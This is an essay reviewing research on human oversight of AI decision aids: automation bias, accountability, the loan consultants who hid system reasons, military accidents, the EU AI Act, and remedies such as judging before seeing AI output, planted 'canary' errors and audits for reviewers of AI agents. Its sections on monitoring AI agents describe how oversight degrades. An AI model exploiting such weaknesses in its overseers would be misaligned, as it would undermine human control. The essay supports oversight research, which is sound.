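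Benk and Sokol borrow a distinction from decision theory. In a small-world problem, people know the options and possible consequences, and they know or can find out the probabilities. In a large-world problem, they do not know all the possible consequences and may not know what they want. In their example, a hiker reaches a fork in the trail as a storm approaches. An AI recommends the left path, correctly stating that it is shorter. The path has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and injures their head. The hiker's trust in the recommendation was well calibrated, but we can infer little from that about whether taking the path was a good decision.

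Benk and Sokol make three objections to calibration. It requires a correct answer to compare the AI's with, and many real decisions have none. It requires a fixed standard, but an AI can change what a person wants while advising them. It also requires a settled question, but deciding which question to ask is often the hard part. The hiker could have dealt with the uncertainty without trusting the AI, by waiting for the fog to clear, turning back or calling somebody with more experience. Benk and Sokol propose that AI systems should also help people choose a strategy and work out their goals.

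The argument is right about the limits of the learning model, because q has no meaning unless somebody can say what counts as a success. In the support office, "Will this student graduate?" has an answer, but "What would be best for this student?" may not. If the AI predicts that a student will drop out and the student leaves to take a good job, the prediction is correct, but the outcome may not be a failure.

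But most large-world decisions contain small-world questions. The hiker still needs to know which path is shorter, and would be worse off with an AI that got this wrong. Lee and See's requirement of specificity also covers part of the example, since a hiker with specific trust would rely on the AI for distances but not for safety. However, the hiker could have specific trust and still not realise that safety matters more than speed.

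Benk and Sokol's alternative is to judge decisions by the process instead of the outcome, but they admit that most people would find it absurd to call the injured hiker's choice successful. Without an agreed outcome, people can also justify a decision more easily afterwards, because they can choose the standard as well as the reasons, and any choice can look like a success by some standard. For example, the hiker can say that the path was shorter, and the support worker can say that the student needed to find their own way.

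Asking an AI to help set the goals would not remove this problem. In the farming trial, the agent's arbitrary preference changed how analysts chose to measure productivity, a higher-level decision of the kind Benk and Sokol want AI to support. Their paper proposes a rough hierarchy of these decisions, but it includes no experiment and does not yet provide a way to tell whether an AI has helped someone clarify their goals or has replaced those goals.

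Benk and Sokol accept calibrating trust as a goal for well-defined problems, so their objection is best read as a limit on where calibration applies. An organisation can ask whether trust in a dropout prediction matches the prediction's accuracy, as long as it does not treat the answer as a judgement of the support the student received.

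## How having to answer for a decision shapes its reasons

The support worker may have to defend a decision to a manager, the student or an appeals panel. A manager may want to know why the worker departed from the system's prediction, while a student is more likely to ask what in their record caused concern. Someone who expects such questions may look for answers before deciding, and may choose the decision that is easiest to defend.

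### Different audiences, different reasons

In *'Let Me Explain'*, Mayer, van den Broek and Karačić (2025) studied experts who had to explain AI decisions they could not easily overrule. One group were loan consultants at a large German bank, who entered a customer's data into a system that approved or rejected the loan. After a rejection, the system gave them a page of reasons, which they often found baffling. One consultant described a customer with an above-average income and no debts whom the system rejected for an "unstable financial situation".

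Consultants hid these pages, for example by not turning the screen towards the customer. They gave their own reasons, such as a new income threshold or a poor credit history, even when the system had given a different one. One said it was convenient to blame inflation, because the customer had no way of knowing. In one meeting, a consultant insisted that a customer must have a negative entry in his credit history, though the customer knew of no unpaid debts.

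This is an unusually clear case of after-the-fact justification, because the consultants had not made the decision. They probably knew, though, that the reasons they gave were not the real ones. They feared that customers would stop valuing their advice after learning that a machine had decided, so they gave the reasons customers expected from a banking expert.

Recruiters at a consumer goods company did the opposite. The senior managers they worked for had long doubted their judgement of job candidates. When an AI system took over the selection, the recruiters presented its personality scores and graphs to the managers as "data-driven facts", even though they struggled to understand these outputs themselves.

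Seed sorters at a plant-breeding company at first acted like the loan consultants. They told supply chain managers that the system had rejected seeds because of their colour, whether or not that was the reason. But the managers had to decide which country to send each batch to, and kept asking for details. The sorters studied the system's images, ran small projects to see which features went with poor growth, and eventually gave more specific explanations.

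The bank's customers rarely challenged the consultants' explanations. One replied, "Okay, if you say so; I guess you know best." Most dealt with a consultant only once or a few times over several years, and some went to another bank without saying what was wrong with the explanation. Harvard Business Review's *When Employees Are Held Accountable for AI-Generated Decisions* (2026), an article about the same research, adds that several customers had noticed the consultants' confusion.

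People seem to give better reasons when their audience can ask informed questions, but three organisations are too few to be sure. The seed managers also had their own interest in a convincing story, because they sometimes used the sorters' explanations to reject buyers' complaints and refuse refunds.

### When agreeing with the AI is easier to defend

People who can overrule an AI have to consider how others will judge their mistakes. Suppose a worker thinks there is a probability p that the AI is wrong. Let F be the blame for following a wrong prediction and O the blame for overriding a right one. A worker who cares only about avoiding blame will follow the AI when:

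p × F < (1 − p) × O, or p < O / (O + F)

Suppose a worker wants to minimise blame. If following a wrong prediction and overriding a right one attract equal blame, the worker will follow the AI whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong. If overriding a right prediction attracts three times as much blame, the worker will override the AI only when more than 75% sure that it is wrong, and so will still follow it when 70% sure. If managers instead say that the worker should have known better than to trust a machine, following a wrong prediction may attract three times as much blame as overriding a right one. The worker will then override the AI whenever the chance that it is wrong exceeds 25%, and so will override some predictions that are probably right.

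Real people also care about the student, but the model shows how having to answer for a decision can push them either way. The dermatologist who would remove a worrying lesion despite the AI's reassurance had a medical reason, and would also have been held responsible for a missed melanoma.

Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, suggest that managers may think the people they answer to value an algorithm's advice. A manager who thinks this might follow the algorithm because doing so will look good in a report, whatever they think of its accuracy.

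Experiments with mock jurors suggest that doctors have some reason to worry about overriding an AI. Michael Bernstein, Brian Sheppard and colleagues (2025) asked American adults to judge a radiologist being sued for missing an abnormality. When the abnormality was a brain bleed, about 56% thought the radiologist had failed in their duty of care if no AI was involved, compared with 73% if an AI had flagged the bleed and 50% if the AI had missed it too. A version about lung cancer showed the same increase when the AI had flagged the abnormality, but almost no difference when the AI had also missed it.

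In every version, the radiologist had missed something real. The experiment therefore measured blame for wrongly rejecting an AI's warning, but not for wrongly accepting one, which might lead to an unnecessary scan or operation. The participants also read short descriptions by themselves, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses and deliberate together.

The effect of disagreeing with an AI may depend on what it recommends. In an earlier experiment, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) found that doctors reduced their risk of liability by accepting an AI's advice to give standard care. When the AI recommended unusual care, rejecting its advice and giving standard care did not similarly reduce their risk.

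### Answering for results and answering for procedure

An organisation can hold people accountable for the outcome of a decision or for the procedure they used to reach it. For example, a support worker accountable for outcomes has to explain why a student dropped out, while one accountable for procedure has to show that they read the record, considered other explanations and had a reason to accept or reject the AI's prediction.

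In 1999, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed decades of experiments on accountability and concluded that it improves thinking only under particular conditions. People are most self-critical when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will answer to a well-informed audience that cares about accuracy and procedure and whose views they do not know. They tend to adopt the audience's view if they know it, and to defend what they did if they have already committed themselves. A worker who first hears of a review after signing off on a decision will probably look for ways to justify it.

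Research on automation began with flight simulations. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students tracked a target while watching gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that told them when to respond. Students with the aid missed 41% of the six events it failed to announce, compared with 3% among students without it. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, they followed it 65% of the time. They knew that the gauges were always accurate and that the aid was not. They estimated that its instructions were 82% accurate, when the true figure was 94%, so their over-reliance did not come from too high an opinion of the aid.

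Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) then tested whether accountability would reduce such errors. Students made fewer of them when they had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. This is good evidence that accountability can help. But both standards concern results more than procedure, so the experiment does not show whether accountability for results works better than accountability for procedure.

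*Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, found that imposing accountability on professional airline pilots in a simulator had no significant effect. However, pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation double-checked it more and made fewer errors. The researchers did not assign this feeling at random, so it may not have caused the difference. Conscientious pilots may simply be more likely both to feel accountable and to check their instruments.

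Later experiments are small and give mixed support to the idea. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a test in which 52 students identified targets in simulated combat. They made more errors with a 60% reliable aid than with an 80% reliable one, but this difference disappeared among students who were held accountable. *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing* comes closer to testing accountability for procedure. Its 40 participants shared a task with an AI agent, and the half who expected to justify their strategy took more time and gave the agent more resources. This suggests they made more effort, but giving an AI more resources doesn't show better judgement of its advice.

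### Choosing not to see the explanation

A bonus that depends on results also makes people accountable for outcomes. *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026) studied how such a bonus affects what people want to know about an AI's prediction. Online participants acted as loan officers for a private American lender offering real $10,000 loans. An AI had rated one of two unemployed applicants as low risk and the other as high risk. Participants could follow the AI's ratings or treat the two applicants equally.

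In his preregistered plan, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment*, Chan (2025) set a target of 2,500 participants for the main experiment. He randomly assigned participants to two kinds of pay. According to Altiorem's *Preference for explainable AI*, a summary of the paper, one group received a fixed bonus of $0.50 and the other received $1 if the loan was repaid. Many participants could choose whether to see the AI's risk ratings, and whether to see an explanation that might reveal that the applicants' race and gender had affected those ratings.

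Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute* reports that about 80% of participants chose to see the ratings, but only about 45% chose to see the explanation. People whose bonus depended on repayment were keener than the others to see the ratings, but less keen to see the explanation. Altiorem reports that they avoided the explanation more often by 8.8 percentage points, or 19.5%, which implies a rise in avoidance from about 45% to 54%. The difference was about 10 points when the instructions drew attention to checking for fairness.

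People with money at stake seem to have been avoiding information about race and gender in particular, rather than skipping explanations because they were hurried or bored. Chan calls this wilful ignorance. The difference between the two pay groups almost vanished when he replaced race and gender with an uninformative detail, whether an applicant's phone number was odd or even. It also faded when he described the explanation as purely financial.

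Not knowing was useful to participants because the explanation could change what they felt able to do. When it showed that race and gender had raised an applicant's predicted risk, participants could no longer say they hadn't known, and they were 7.4 percentage points more likely to treat the applicants equally. Altiorem describes this as a 40.6% increase, which implies the share rose from roughly 18% to 26%. Most participants still did not choose equal treatment.

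Someone who declines the explanation can honestly tell a manager that the system rated the applicant as high risk. They do not have to invent a reason afterwards, because they have avoided learning the fact that would undermine this one. But the defence is weak if the audience knows that they declined the explanation. Other participants, who could pay a small amount to reduce a decision-maker's earnings, imposed penalties averaging 13.3% of earnings on people who had a stake in repayment and accepted a biased recommendation. The penalties were 51% higher for people who had declined the explanation.

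A second experiment showed that people can undervalue explanations even without a moral conflict. Participants considered a loan that an AI had labelled high risk, possibly because the borrower had been out of work for two years. They said how much they would pay to learn whether the gap was the cause, and then learned that the borrower had spent those years earning a professional certificate. This made the explanation more valuable, because participants could now discount the label if the gap had caused it. But the amount they would pay fell by 25.6%. It rose, by 23.7%, only when Chan explained the logic to them.

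The main experiment offered online participants a one-dollar bonus. A real loan officer has more to gain from repaid loans but also more to lose if a regulator finds discrimination, so the effect at a bank could be much larger or smaller.

### Reconstructing an operator's reading after a disaster

Investigators sometimes have to work out how someone interpreted an automated system after that interpretation has led to deaths. Humr and colleagues argue that in four military accidents, people trusted automated technology too much because they misinterpreted information from it. Two of these accidents show that this description fits some cases better than others.

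On 3 July 1988, the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The crew, who were fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter. Several of them reported that it was descending towards the ship, but recordings from the ship's Aegis combat system showed that it was climbing and sending a civilian identification signal.

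The official inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, concluded that Aegis had worked as designed. It suggested that crew members under stress had unconsciously distorted the data to fit the attack they expected, and called this "scenario fulfillment". If so, they mistakenly trusted their expectations over correct data from Aegis.

The recordings show what data the system held, but not what each person looked at or understood. The large displays did not show altitude, so operators had to compare successive readings on smaller screens to tell whether an aircraft was climbing. The number that the system used to track the airliner also changed during the incident, and the old number went to a distant aircraft that really was descending. Another possible explanation is that someone asked about the old number and received that aircraft's data.

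Crew members' memories cannot settle the question. In the flight-simulator study, Mosier and colleagues found that pilots describing their decisions were likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. A sailor who sincerely recalled falling altitude readings may have seen them, or added them to the memory later because they would have justified the shot.

The Patriot shootings of 2003 are a clearer case of over-reliance. During the invasion of Iraq, American crews using the Patriot air-defence system shot down a British Tornado, killing both people aboard, and later an American F/A-18, killing the pilot. The system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile.

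A British board of inquiry found that the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had followed the rules for self-defence. The contributing causes it listed included the system's broad criteria for recognising missiles, the crew's training and the lack of a working friend-or-foe signal. The board thought a fault on the aircraft was the most likely reason for the missing signal, but could not be certain. The US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot operated largely automatically and that its operators were trained to trust the software. It published only a short summary, so outsiders know little about what the crews considered before they fired.

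### The moral crumple zone

After a disaster, investigators can describe the same event as an operator's error or as a failure of design and training. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish has warned that the operator may take too much of the blame, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. In her 2019 paper, quoted in The Straits Times' *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, she writes that a human in a complex system may become the part that "bears the brunt of the moral and legal responsibilities when the overall system malfunctions".

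The *Vincennes* inquiry illustrates the risk. It found that Aegis had worked as designed, but a display can do that and still make a climbing aircraft hard to recognise. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from Georgetown University's CSET, similarly concludes from the design of airliners that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained pilots. The British Patriot inquiry partly avoided the problem because it examined the system's classification rules as well as the crew.

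Loan consultants are in a similar but milder position. They cannot change the system's decision, but they have to face the customer, who may conclude that the consultant is incompetent.

Operators can still be at fault under this idea. A person with time, training and reliable instruments can reasonably be expected to use them. The opposite danger is that the machine will shield people from feeling responsible. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* calls this a "moral buffer" and warns that it could erode accountability, particularly when people see the system as a legitimate authority. The same person can feel less responsible when following the machine and then take most of the blame when it fails.

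### What EU law requires of human overseers

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for high-risk AI systems, which include those that assess people's creditworthiness. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
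- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene or stop it safely

For some systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Another article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

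These duties have not started yet. A 2026 amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as credit and recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

Article 14 mostly concerns what overseers are able to do, which may not be enough. Chan's participants could see why the AI had flagged an applicant, but more than half chose not to look. Making people aware of bias may also have a limited effect. In another flight-simulation experiment, Skitka, Mosier and colleagues found that training people about automation bias reduced how many of the aid's wrong instructions they followed, but not how many events they missed when the aid gave no alert. Pairs made both kinds of error as often as people working alone, which raises doubts about relying on a second person. However, those pairs worked together, and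 the Act requires separate confirmation.

Other rules cover the reasons people receive. The Act gives people affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to a clear explanation of the AI's role, which would make it harder for a bank to hide that role. Harvard Business Review notes that in 2023 the US consumer finance regulator reminded lenders that they must give "specific" and "accurate" reasons when they use AI to refuse credit. A consultant who invents an income threshold would fail that standard even if the refusal was sound.

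### Whether to require a human overseer

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. Green argues that people generally cannot provide the oversight these policies expect, because they defer to bad advice and override good advice. The policies therefore give a false sense of security. An agency can justify adopting a flawed algorithm by saying that an official will check it, then blame the official when the algorithm goes wrong.

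Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, before they adopt one. The public could then review the plan and reject it. In the support office, managers would have to test whether workers could recognise the system's wrong predictions before citing those workers as a safeguard.

The evidence on over-reliance supports much of this criticism. Spatola similarly objects to the common assumption that transparency and human review largely solve the accountability problem. Review is even less effective when it is rushed, because a person with seconds to approve each output can do little more than agree. The Straits Times warns that an illusion of human control can be more dangerous than an obvious lack of it.

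But some overseers catch errors, as the child-welfare workers did when their tool miscalculated its scores. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to evaluate an AI's recommendations critically. A person can also listen to an applicant who says the data are wrong, and can be made to explain the decision on appeal.

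Green's argument is therefore stronger against treating human oversight as proof of safety than against having oversight. The child-welfare workers could see the correct records and had the authority to act on them, while the German loan consultants had to defend decisions they could neither understand nor change. Both arrangements would satisfy a law that only required a human to be involved.

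## Which ways of working reduce rationalisation

People who are free to overrule an AI system may still accept its output out of habit and find a reason afterwards. Organisations can try to prevent this by changing when people see the output, what it contains and what they have to record.

Some of these changes only make people follow the AI less often. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) applies a stricter standard, which is whether people can tell correct advice from incorrect and act on the difference. In an experiment with 400 people, *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) tested a permanent disclaimer, highlighting that marked where the AI was uncertain, and advice that implied an answer without stating it. Each reduced over-reliance in at least some versions of the task. But people generally got no better at separating good advice from bad, and some became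 more confident after relying on the AI when they shouldn't have, or the reverse.

### Judging first

The simplest remedy is to have people record their own judgement before they see the AI's. In the student support office, a worker would read the student's record, write "70% likely to graduate" and only then open the prediction. If the worker's estimate and the prediction agree, that is informative, because the prediction cannot have influenced the estimate. Writing the estimate down also stops the worker from misremembering their first opinion, as the students did in the busing experiment.

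Recording a probability is more useful than recording "yes" or "no", because it helps the worker decide what to do about a disagreement. Suppose the worker's 70% is well calibrated, the system is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. The worker's odds that the student will graduate are 7 to 3. If the system predicts "dropout", Bayes' rule divides those odds by 4 (the system's odds of being right):

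(7 / 3) × (1 / 4) ≈ 0.58, or a 37% chance of graduating

The worker should now side with the system. A worker who had started out 90% confident in their own answer would end at 69%, and should keep that answer. A worker who hadn't written down their starting estimate would have to reconstruct it after seeing the prediction, and might unknowingly adjust it to fit.

The main risk of judging before seeing the AI's output is that people will defend whatever they have written down, much as the endoscopists kept to their first diagnoses. Judging first also gives only limited protection against the AI's influence, as the hiring experiment showed, and it is slow because people have to do the whole task before they get any help.

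If people are asked whether they agree with an AI output they have already seen, their answer cannot serve as independent evidence, because the output may have influenced it. In Humr and Canan's experiment, answering such a question seemed, if anything, to make people slightly more willing to delegate to the AI.

### Forced pauses

Psychologists use "cognitive forcing" to mean procedures that interrupt a quick judgement and make people think. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where examples include checklists and "diagnostic time-outs". Results in medicine were mixed even before AI. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes a checklist that helped medical students diagnose practice cases, but also a study in which training students in forcing strategies did not reduce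 their errors.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) compared ways of presenting AI advice. They analysed the answers of 199 people who were shown pictures of meals and asked to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting, lower-carbohydrate one. In 75% of cases, a simulated AI identified the right ingredient to remove. Some people saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others saw the suggestion only after making their own decision, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button.

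| Help from the AI | Chose the right ingredient to remove, all questions | Chose the right ingredient to remove, when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 49% |
| Immediate suggestion and explanation | 56% | 8% |
| Suggestion and explanation with cognitive forcing | 57% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, forcing reduced the share of people who followed it from 64% to 48%, but overall accuracy hardly changed. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions. For the questions it got right, the averages imply that people were correct about 72% of the time with immediate advice and 67% with forcing, so forcing seems to have lost them some of the benefit of the AI's correct answers. Forcing could still be worthwhile where following a wrong output does more harm than rejecting a right one.

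The three kinds of forcing did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show whether judging first works better than waiting. People found the system more complex with forcing. When the AI was wrong, they did best with the versions they liked and trusted least. The improvement was concentrated among people who enjoy demanding thought. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises a later study in which 373 participants made psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence. Three forcing procedures failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced, and they were least successful with people who do not enjoy demanding thought.

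### Evidence in place of a recommendation

In 2023, the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed "evaluative AI", in which the person chooses which options to consider and the system gives evidence for and against each one, without recommending any. The support worker might ask for evidence on whether the student will graduate, and learn that the student's attendance counts in favour and the unpaid fees count against. Without a recommendation, the worker has less reason to start with a system's conclusion and look for arguments to support it.

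An experiment on a simpler change gives this idea some indirect support. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (2022), 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts decided whether to send medical help or the police to people in a mental health crisis. Without AI, their decisions showed no bias. When a biased AI recommended what to do, both groups chose the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When the same AI only flagged something about the case, their decisions remained unbiased.

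The flags may have worked simply because people paid less attention to them. Paying less attention protects people from a bad system but could also stop them from benefiting from a good one.

Presenting more evidence could also make rationalisation easier. People looking for support for a first hunch, as some users of the prescription tool were, can find plenty in a list of points for and against every option. Breaking advice into parts may not help either. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that people were less likely to correct an AI's errors when it gave separate advice for each type of data it had analysed.

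### Counter-arguments

An AI system could keep its recommendation and add the best argument against it. In the farming trial, the agent argued for only one of two reasonable options, so a matching argument for the other would have addressed the problem directly.

In 1984, Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston gave people mixed evidence about the death penalty. Telling them to be fair and unbiased did little, but they became less biased when told to ask themselves whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had found the opposite.

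Reading a counter-argument from an AI may not work as well as thinking of one. A language model can argue against a right answer as fluently as against a wrong one, so the existence of a counter-argument is not evidence of whether the recommendation is correct. A counter-argument is useful only if it includes something the reader can check, such as a payment that the system missed. Otherwise, it may just make people doubt good advice.

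A system might therefore give arguments only when they are likely to help. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) proposes showing supporting explanations when a user's trust is low. Similarly, a system could show counter-arguments when trust is high. But it would first have to estimate the user's trust.

*CRiDiT* (Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi, 2026) describes a chatbot that tries to correct users' trust in it. The chatbot estimates the user's trust, mostly from how often they accept its outputs, and compares this with an estimate of its own trustworthiness. Across 15 sessions, the researchers observed corrections in six cases of over-trust, and the gap between the two estimates narrowed in all six. This is weak evidence, because an observer's ratings determined the trustworthiness estimate, and a rise in that estimate could have narrowed the gap without any change in the user's trust.

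### Adjusting confidence figures

Many systems show a probability with each prediction. *Engaging with AI* (2025) found that seeing the AI's confidence helped people rely on it less when it was wrong. However, people may not treat 90% as 90%. According to prospect theory, a psychological account of how people make risky choices, they give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. A common formula for the weight they give to a probability p is:

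w(p) = p^γ / [p^γ + (1 − p)^γ]^(1/γ)

Researchers estimated γ = 0.71 from a survey of Americans. At that value, people treat 90% as about 79%, and 10% as about 17%. A system would have to display about 91% to make someone act as if the probability were 80%.

In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) tested whether adjusting a model's probabilities changes how closely people's decisions follow its predictions. They asked 150 people how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity after seeing a rain forecast, and 175 people how likely they would be to approve a loan. Correcting the probabilities to match how often the predictions came true had little effect. When the researchers also adjusted the probabilities for how people perceive them, decisions followed the predictions significantly more closely in both tasks, although reported trust did not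 change.

Following predictions more closely is not always an improvement. A loan officer may have good reasons to depart from a prediction, unlike someone who has only a rain forecast to go on.

The adjustment also means displaying a number that the developers know is wrong. A loan officer who takes 91% literally will be misled, and copying it into a report will mislead others. An officer who compares the displayed figures with outcomes will conclude that the system is overconfident. Stating the true figure as a frequency ("about 80 of 100 borrowers like this repay") would avoid the deception, but Nizri and colleagues did not test whether this works as well as the adjustment.

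### Outcome feedback and override audits

After a decision, an organisation can tell people how the case turned out. Nizri and colleagues did this after each of the 20 cases in their experiments. The group that reported the least trust saw outcomes chosen at random, which made the predictions worthless. Twenty outcomes were therefore enough for people to notice a useless system. But trust did not differ significantly among the other groups, even though some saw overconfident probabilities and others saw accurate ones. Every group received feedback, so the experiments cannot show how much it helped.

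People can also explain away the errors they learn about, so the organisation itself should keep count of them. It should decide which cases to exclude before anybody knows the outcome.

An override audit checks how often people were right when they departed from the AI, based on what happened afterwards. Suppose an audit of yes-or-no decisions finds that a team was right in 40 of 100 overrides, when it needed more than 50 to improve on the AI. The margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so the overrides are probably doing harm. For one worker with ten overrides, the margin would be about 30 points, which is too wide to judge that worker's overrides.

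Lenders have the same problem as the courts, because they never learn whether the people they turned down would have repaid. They can check whether an officer was right to override the AI when the officer approved the loan, but not when the officer refused it. To fill this gap, a lender could approve a small random sample of the refused applications, but some of those borrowers would default.

### Planting errors to measure detection

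Override audits take time because they depend on outcomes. A faster method is to insert known errors into the AI's output and count how many of those errors people catch. Airports already do something similar with software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends the method for people who oversee AI systems and calls the planted errors "canaries".

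Planted errors can also give an estimate of how many real errors people miss. Suppose reviewers catch 12 of 20 planted errors, or 60%, and also catch 30 real ones. If the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones:

estimated real errors = 30 / 0.6 = 50

The reviewers have therefore missed about 20 real errors. With only 20 planted errors, the 60% catch rate has a margin of error of about 21 points, so the number missed could plausibly be from about 7 to 47. The team also has to count how often reviewers reject correct outputs, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every planted error.

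Planting errors makes an AI look less accurate than it is. If the AI is right on 950 of 1,000 outputs and a manager adds 50 planted errors, reviewers who catch every error will think it is right about 90% of the time instead of 95%. Managers should reveal which errors they planted, and must do so before anyone acts on one.

### Whether written reasons improve judgement

Requiring a written reason might make people think, or it might just give them practice at writing justifications. *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) tested this in a university data science course. Students drafted a short research proposal and received eight suggestions on it from a language model. Four were sound, and four had deliberate flaws, such as a made-up theory with fictitious references. The researchers randomly assigned 65 students to only accept or reject each suggestion, and 64 to also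 write a brief reason for each decision.

| | Accepted flawed suggestions | Accepted sound suggestions | Accepted all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision only | 65% | 81% | 31% |
| Decision and written reason | 41% | 86% | 16% |

Students who wrote reasons accepted far fewer flawed suggestions and no fewer sound ones. Writing reasons thus helped them tell the two apart, which many other remedies fail to do. In a third group, which could accept everything with a single choice, 32% did so. Making students decide on each suggestion separately made almost no difference, which suggests that the improvement came from asking for reasons.

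Students often gave poor reasons. Some wrote "worth adding" or repeated the AI's claim that a change would improve the flow. One of the most common responses to the made-up theory was to reject it because it did not fit the student's argument. Only 14 of the students who rejected it mentioned that it might be false. Many students therefore made the right decision for a reason that would not have helped them spot another invented reference.

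The experiment cannot show why the requirement worked. Writing a reason takes time, and the extra time may have helped. Being asked for a reason may also have made students suspect that some suggestions were bad. Tao and colleagues doubt that suspicion explains the result, because students did not reject more of the sound suggestions. But suspicion could have led students to check more carefully, which would produce the same pattern.

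Among students who did not accept everything, the median decision time was 297 seconds with reasons and 121 without. The benefit would probably be smaller in everyday work, because half of the experiment's suggestions were flawed. A 24-point drop in acceptance prevents 12 mistakes per 100 suggestions if 50 are flawed, but only about two if 10 are.

Requiring reasons can improve judgement, at least when people write them while deciding. The experiment did not test reasons written after the decision was final. Its results also suggest that managers should not treat a well-written reason as proof of careful thought, or a poor one as proof of a bad decision.

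### Supports for people who oversee AI agents

Mitchell and colleagues focus mainly on AI agents, which repeatedly ask a person for approval as they work. They argue that prolonged use of such systems weakens the attention and skills people need to oversee them, or in their words, "oversight degrades the overseer". They draw on earlier research to propose a long list of supports, but do not test any of them.

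*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticises most work on oversight as either conceptual or reliant on artificial checking tasks. The table shows which of the main proposals have support from the experiments described here.

| Proposed support | Evidence from experiments with AI advice |
|---|---|
| Record a view before seeing the AI's | Tested: fewer AI errors accepted, no clear gain in overall accuracy |
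| Choose whether and when to see the AI's output | Tested in the same experiment, with similar results |
| Answer questions such as "what evidence would change your mind?" | Partly tested: similar questions have helped people spot flawed claims |
| Review related actions as a batch | Partly tested: students accepted everything about as often in a batch as one by one |
| Require approval only for important actions | Proposal |
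| Track review times, disagreements and requests for more evidence | Proposal |
| Plant errors and audit past decisions | Proposal |
| Practise without AI, take breaks and rotate tasks | Proposal |
| Choose reviewers who do not benefit from approving the output | Proposal |

The evidence on questions comes from earlier research that *Is That Clear?* (2026) summarises. The two new monitoring ideas are to check whether reviewers still ask for more information when the stakes rise, and whether an agent's writing becomes more confident or easier to skim as its reviewer gets tired.

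Mitchell and colleagues argue that breaks, rotation, audits and planted errors will keep working even when a reviewer's judgement has declined. This is plausible, because none of them requires a tired person to notice that they are tired. But they also acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is workplace surveillance, and that people may try to score well on the measure instead of reviewing carefully. If managers reward long reviews, for example, a reviewer can leave the window open while doing something else.

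### A procedure for a hospital team

Suppose a team of radiologists uses an AI system that looks for lesions on chest X-rays. The team could combine several of these remedies, using the full procedure on a random tenth of scans to save time:

1. The radiologist examines the scan without the AI and records whether there is a lesion and how sure they are.
2. The AI's answer appears, and the software saves it.
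3. The radiologist records a final answer. If it differs from their first answer or the AI's, they also write a sentence pointing to the evidence for it.
4. Later, a colleague who has not seen any of these answers uses follow-up scans and test results to record whether there was a lesion.

The team also plants occasional errors in the AI's output, which the software reveals before anybody sends a report.

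| Recorded item | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| First answer and confidence | How accurate the radiologist is without AI, and whether their confidence is justified |
| AI's answer and software version | How accurate the AI is, and whether an update has changed this |
| Final answer | Whether the radiologist moved towards the AI |
| Written reason | Whether a colleague can find the evidence, though not what caused the decision |
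| Time spent | Whether reviews are getting shorter while agreement stays the same |
| Later diagnosis | Whether changes and overrides were right, and which errors the radiologist and the AI shared |
| Response to planted errors | Roughly how many of the AI's errors the team misses |

Suppose the team has records for 1,000 scans, and the radiologist's first answer differed from the AI's in 150 of them. In 100 of these cases the radiologist switched to the AI's answer, which was right 80 times. In the other 50, the radiologist kept their own answer and was right 20 times. The final answers were right 60 more times than the radiologist's first answers, but ten fewer times than the AI's.

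Without the first answers, the team would see only 50 overrides and 950 agreements. It could not tell that the AI had changed 100 answers, or that 20 of those changes were for the worse.

The radiologists were right in 40% of their overrides, but with only 50 cases the true rate could be from about 26% to 54%. The team should collect more cases before telling anyone to stop overruling the AI. It should also follow up the scans on which the radiologist and the AI agreed from the start, because both may have missed the same lesion.
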